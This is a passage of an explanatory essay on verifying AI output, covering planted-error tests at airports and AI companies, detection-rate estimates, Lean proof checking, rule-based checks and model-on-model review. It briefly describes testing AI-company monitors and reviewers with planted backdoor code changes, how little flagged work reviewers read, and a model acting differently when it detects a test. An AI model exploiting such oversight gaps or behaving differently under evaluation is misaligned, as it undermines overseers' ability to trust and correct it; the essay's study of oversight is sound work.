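Airports have the most experience with this method. Many use software that adds stored images of guns, knives or bombs to X-rays of real luggage, a technique called threat image projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that the technique makes threats appear more often, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and identifies those who perform poorly. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the planted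 threats on average.

Medical laboratories face a similar test. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) note in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that US laboratories must process samples whose results are known but not disclosed to them, alongside samples from real patients, or face sanctions. They propose a comparable test for companies whose AI agents do much of their research. Someone would plant flaws in the agents' activity, such as a code change with a hidden "backdoor" that lets an intruder in. The test would measure the share of planted flaws that get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers.

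Outside researchers have already run such tests on the monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. These reviewers see very little of the agents' work. At Anthropic, they read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that the monitors flag each week. A test of the whole process could therefore give a poor result even if the reviewers were excellent. For example, if the monitors flag 90% of the planted flaws, an automatic filter passes half of those to a reviewer, and the reviewer recognises 80% of the flaws she sees, the process catches only 36%.

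### Estimating a detection rate

Suppose a law firm plants 40 errors among 1,000 drafts in a month, and the lawyer reviewing them catches 28. Her estimated detection rate is 70%, but with so few planted errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 82%. The firm could not confidently distinguish her from a colleague who catches 60%. If it planted 400 errors and she caught 280, the interval would narrow to between 65% and 74%.

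The same figures can provide an estimate of the errors that she missed. Suppose that she also found 14 genuine errors that month. If she catches genuine errors at the same rate as planted ones, then:

genuine errors in total = genuine errors found ÷ detection rate = 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20

She probably missed about six errors. With a detection rate of 82%, she would have missed about three, and with 55%, about 11. The uncertainty is larger than this range suggests, because the number she found also depends on chance. Even so, the firm learns much more from this estimate than it could from a log of corrections, which would show only the 14 errors she corrected.

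Planted errors do not measure how often a reviewer makes false corrections. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers, and the best one caught 71. The test did not count false alarms, so a system that objected to every sentence could have scored 100. To measure false corrections, the firm would need to include drafts that a more thorough expert had confirmed were sound. If the lawyer reviewed 300 of those without introducing an error into any of them, the firm could be fairly sure that her false correction rate was below 1%.

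### Why realistic plants matter

The estimate assumes that planted and genuine errors are equally easy to find. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images with planted threats. After the researchers corrected for how they had chosen the images, 34% showed a visible flaw or an unrealistic situation. Some objects seemed to pass through other items in the luggage, and screeners described guns lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put one. At least one of these problems affected 65% of threats added to loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of those added to bags.

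Such flaws could inflate the detection rate a lot, though the ratings do not show by how much. If a screener caught all of the 34% that looked wrong and 60% of the rest, her measured rate would be 74%, but her rate for realistic threats would be only 60%. She might also learn to look for signs of planting instead of for weapons.

The mix of planted errors matters as much as their appearance. The lawyer in the earlier example catches 90% of invented citations and half of omitted rulings. If the firm plants only invented citations, which are easy to make up, it will measure a 90% detection rate. It can also plant omissions by deleting a ruling from a sound draft. Litvak deleted information from some of the papers, and all seven errors that none of the AI reviewers caught were deletions.

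People may also behave differently when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues warn that tests with planted errors probably overstate how often reviewers catch errors in ordinary work. An organisation can reduce this problem by planting errors throughout the year instead of during an announced week. It also needs a reliable record of every planted error, because any that the lawyer misses will reach a client unless someone removes it after she signs the draft.

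### Making errors seem more common

Planted errors can also improve detection, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. If 10 of the firm's 1,000 drafts contain a genuine error, the lawyer sees an error in 1 of every 100 drafts. Planting errors in 40 of the sound drafts raises that to 1 in 20.

The ratio of sound to wrong drafts falls from 99:1 to 19:1, so by the earlier threshold rule, the lawyer should flag a draft on about a fifth as much evidence as before. She will catch more errors but also reject more sound work. This is an improvement if she was less cautious than her client would want, but it does harm if the extra false corrections outnumber the errors she catches.

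Airports can tolerate false alarms more easily. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains that when a screener suspects a threat, staff carry out a second search, typically by testing for traces of explosives and opening the bag. A false alarm therefore takes a few minutes to resolve and doesn't make a harmless bag dangerous. A law firm could do the same by having the lawyer mark suspicious passages and check them against the sources before she changes anything.

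Planted errors are less certain to improve detection than to help measure it. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that frequent feedback could improve screeners' performance, citing research on motivation, but their study measured only how realistic the images were. A firm could test the effect by planting errors in only some lawyers' work, then having an expert recheck a sample of drafts from both groups for genuine errors.

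| Remedy | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure and confidence colours | Registered trial with no results in its registration | A reassuring colour on a wrong answer could lower detection |
| Deciding first and other forcing steps | Right answers rose from 8% to 27% when the AI was wrong (Buçinca and colleagues), but no clear gain with plans from a language model (Ghosh and colleagues) | Extra time, and possibly more false corrections |
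| Routing by confidence | 74.9% accuracy against 72.3% when people judged everything, in less than half the time (Agarwal and colleagues) | Nobody reviews confident errors |
| Planted errors | Routine use at airports (Riz à Porta and colleagues), but no published test of human reviewers at AI companies (Pistillo and colleagues) | Unrealistic plants give a misleading detection rate |

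## Checks that do not rely on a person reading

Software can also check a model's output, without the fatigue or the lapses in attention that people have when errors are rare. A proof checker can guarantee that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions. Tests and rules can show that an output meets requirements that someone has written down. A second model can comment on almost any kind of work, but its approval doesn't guarantee that the work is correct.

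### Formal proof checking

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or models write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check every step. For example, to prove that the square of an even number is even, one can write the even number n as 2k, where k is a whole number. Then n² equals 4k², which is twice 2k² and therefore even. In Lean, each of these steps must follow from a definition, an axiom (a basic assumption) or an earlier theorem, according to fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel checks that it does. If someone wrote that n² equals 2k², the kernel would reject the proof, even if the rest looked plausible.

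A mathematician who accepts a Lean proof has to trust Lean's kernel but not whoever wrote the proof. A language model can write the proof by trial and error, and nobody has to read it.

Computer checking matters most for very long proofs. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, mathematicians checked it for two months before one of them asked a question that exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed about a year to repair it. In August 2026, dozens of Anthropic's Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. A person who spent ten seconds on each of its 13 million lines would need about 18 years of full-time work, while a computer with 96 processor cores can check them in about six hours.

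Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote none of the mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents used a platform that checked each of 29,511 theorems separately, treating the theorems each one relied on as true. In principle, two false theorems could have passed by relying on each other, so the researchers rebuilt the whole proof as a single project. This build would have failed if any step lacked a proof or if the result needed more than Lean's three standard axioms. Another tool confirmed that the final statement matched a reference version, and a second, independently written kernel also accepted the proof. The second kernel was a sensible precaution because Lean (2026) had disclosed and fixed a bug in July that could let a malicious program make the main kernel accept a false statement.

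Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes an even larger project, a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians originally proved it in some 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. Staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of agents, which produced the computer-checked version, with 43.1 million lines, in 24 days.

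The formalization exposed errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints and mistakes in tables, but Axiom had to resolve 34 more serious discrepancies. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) proves with a different argument. The classification was correct, but faulty steps remained in its published proof after experts had been reading it for decades.

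### What people still have to check

The kernel checks that a proof proves its formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the possible mismatch "specification risk" and leave responsibility for it with people.

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who examined the Fermat proof, describes a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows a, b and c to be zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but nobody could prove it, so the mistake would eventually come to light. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally restricted n to multiples of 4, a case that Fermat himself could prove, Lean would accept a short proof of a much weaker theorem.

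How much a person has to read depends on the theorem. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line and uses only well-established definitions. The agents' own definitions appear only in the proof, so a badly chosen one could not weaken the result. The statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. That is roughly one in every 7,700 lines of the project, but they include the definitions of 26 exceptional groups, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

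He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and no proof could pass. This reasoning does not rule out a definition so loose that it adds extra groups to the list, because extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove.

A computer-checked proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. One paper concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume that the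 code covered the main result.

### Tests and rules

Proof assistants can check programs as well as theorems. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean, ran its tests, and then proved the code correct for every possible input. Tests alone could not have shown this, because even a function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 580,000 years.

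A proof about a program shows only that the program meets its specification, which may leave out something the program needs to do. For example, a specification for a compression program might require only that decompressing a file always returns the original. A program that left every file unchanged would meet this specification without compressing anything.

Tests have the same weakness and cover only the inputs that someone chose. A program can pass hundreds of tests and still have a security flaw because none of them included the inputs an attacker would try. A right answer that came from a bad method can also pass a test, as happened with the agent that analysed only one fruit fly.

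Fixed rules can check parts of a document. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system with such checks that drafts damage reports on medical devices for an expert witness in Germany. Before the model writes anything, the system checks that the case file contains the required information. After the model writes a draft, the system extracts the dates, identifiers and numbers and compares them with the file. It treats "03.11.2024" and "2024-11-03" as the same date but flags a serial number with two characters swapped. It also estimates how close each sentence is in meaning to the file, because a correct sentence may paraphrase the file instead of matching it exactly.

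The researchers altered some content and removed some, then ran 100 tests of each kind of check:

| What the system checked | False content it caught | Missing content it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Required information, before drafting | not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, identifiers and numbers | 83% | 90% |
| Phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Free-text statements | 72% | 65% |

The first check caught everything because someone had listed in advance what a report needs, so any omission left an empty field. No such list existed for free-text statements, and the system missed about a third of the omissions there. The system has to recognise serial numbers in the text before it can do the simple work of comparing them, which may be why it missed 17% of the false entries in the second row. These detection rates do not include false alarms.

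The checks did not replace the expert's own reading. He wrote three reports with the system and three without it. With the system, writing took half as long but the final review took twice as long, and total time fell by 30%. Results from six reports by one person are only a rough guide, but they suggest that some of the work moved from writing to checking.

### Models that review models

A second model can review claims that no rule covers. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested this on 30 pieces of Korean-language code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. One review by Claude in a new session and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the 150 errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude.

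The difference may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from using two models. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the gap between them could be due to chance. The 56.7% is also a favourable figure. Each model reviewed everything three times, and some mixed pairs matched as few as 44.7% of the errors. The software that scored the reviews compared their wording with a Korean answer key. Most of Claude's reviews in the main comparison were in English, so Claude may have received too little credit. Newer models may do better than any of these.

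Even the best mixed pair missed 65 errors, compared with about 54 expected if the two models' misses had been unrelated. Some of the extra errors were probably just hard to catch, but models can also miss the same errors because they learned from much of the same text. If thousands of web pages repeat a misconception, one model may include it in a draft and another may approve it.

Song cites a study by Kim and colleagues (2025) of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had chosen independently among three equally tempting wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so a second model may become less useful as a check as models improve.

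Using a model from another developer can still help, because a model trained differently is more likely to make different mistakes. When Claude did two reviews, both caught an average of 52% of the planted errors that at least one caught. That overlap was 59% when GPT-5.4 did both reviews and 46% when each model did one. Neither model was good at noticing omissions, though. GPT-5.4 caught 58% of the factual errors but only 21% of the missing functions, and Claude caught 48% and 19%.

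Model reviewers also create work. On average, about 70% of the problems that Claude and GPT-5.4 reported matched no planted error. Some may have been genuine defects in the original drafts, but others seem to have been false alarms, such as claims that a real software tool did not exist. If a person has to sort through these reports, the organisation still relies on human review, now at a later stage.

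The wording of the request can matter as much as adding a second reviewer. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, after planting 145 errors in 55 of them. The models caught 12.1% of the errors with ordinary instructions and 22.2% when the request also told them to cross-check numbers, tables and figures. They also scored papers more generously than human reviewers did, giving an average of at least 7 out of 10 to papers that the human reviewers had clearly rejected with an average of 3.4.

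Both models were well behind the current leaders, so their low detection rates are poor evidence about today's best AI reviewers. The best AI reviewer in Litvak's test caught 71% of errors, though that test used different papers and errors. Such varied results are a reason to test any model reviewer before relying on it. Testing a model is easier than testing a person, because a model can review thousands of planted errors overnight. But a model that detects that it is being tested may check more carefully than it does in ordinary use.

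### How far software firms have moved

In the LeadDev survey of engineers that Kerner reported, sponsored by the code-review company CodeRabbit, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on AI coding agents to review the code those agents had written. But 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before it went into the product, so most organisations that use agents to review code seem to have kept human review too. In a separate 2026 LeadDev report, 68% said AI had influenced how they reviewed code, and 86% of that group used it to find problems before a person looked.

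This order could weaken the human check. A developer who sees that an AI has found nothing wrong has a reason to relax, as the breast-screening readers did when the AI marked no cancer. Many developers already review AI-generated changes they don't fully understand. In the survey, 58% said they understood the intent of the changes but not every detail, and another 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests.

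Nearly three-quarters of respondents said that a person always or usually verified what an AI reviewer flagged. Verifying flags can catch the AI's false alarms but not the errors it missed. Only 22% said their organisations tracked defects that reached users, so most respondents would struggle to tell whether the AI reviews were working.

### Whether developers can stop reading code

Some developers want to end line-by-line human review. Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, describes working under a rule that he reads none of the code. Automatic rules block common faults such as duplicated code. Several models then review each change, with one seeing only the change, another the whole codebase and a third only the requirements. Martin writes the requirements himself and tries out the finished program. For a service that reports live football scores, he would check that the scores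 match the real games, that answers arrive within a fifth of a second, and that no passwords appear in the logs.

He argues that human review never guaranteed bug-free code and that, in his experience, it was mostly about style and other developers' egos. A model can review the code again cheaply and can also fix the problems it finds. Monperrus reached a similar conclusion. Both are right that the alternative to automatic review is an imperfect human check.

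Martin admits that "it isn't safe to stop reading code" and accepts more faults in exchange for speed. Developers used to learn how the whole system worked by reading one another's changes, and he regrets losing this benefit, which error counts would not measure. If developers stop reading changes, fewer people will know enough to write good requirements or repair a serious failure.

In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) uses agents to sort incoming changes but argues that deciding whether to trust a change is now the hard part of engineering, and that review is the most valuable engineering skill. He thinks no single answer suits everyone, since someone building a side project for a dozen users and a team maintaining a ten-year-old business system have almost no constraints in common.

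The difference lies largely in how easily failures are noticed. If the football service displays a wrong score, users will complain and an agent can fix it within the hour. If a flaw lets strangers read customers' payment records, the program may appear to work perfectly until someone exploits the flaw. Martin's checks would reveal it only if he, a rule or one of the models had checked for it. The case for giving up human reading is therefore good only where errors are both visible and easy to reverse.

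CodeRabbit applies a similar distinction to its own code. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of its low-risk changes went out without human review. He would send changes to payments, access permissions or databases to an engineer who knows that area. The company also tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and engineers who release risky changes without asking for a review are no longer allowed to skip reviews. The policy depends on sorting changes correctly, but 68% of the survey's respondents said reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed closer review.

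### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One likely reason is that developers can train a model on huge numbers of tasks when software can score the answers. This makes it harder to replace human reviewers with automatic checks, which work best on the tasks where models have improved most and worst where people most need help.

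For the lawyer's memorandum, which contains both kinds of task, the available checks might be:

| Question about the draft | Automatic check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Do the six cited rulings exist? | Look them up in a court database | Very little |
| Are the quotations accurate? | Compare them with the text of the rulings | Whether the draft takes them out of context |
| Is there a contrary ruling? | Have several models search for one | Whether all of them missed it |
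| Would a court enforce the clause? | Ask another model for its opinion | Whether either model is right |

People can move some questions towards the top of this table. A firm could list the leading rulings on each common type of clause, and software could then flag any draft that failed to discuss them. Someone would have to choose the rulings and update the list when the law changed, but one lawyer's work would be used to check hundreds of drafts.

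The last question is harder to check without a human reader, because answering it requires a forecast. Two models that agree may both be wrong, and the client may act on their advice years before a court settles the matter, if one ever does.
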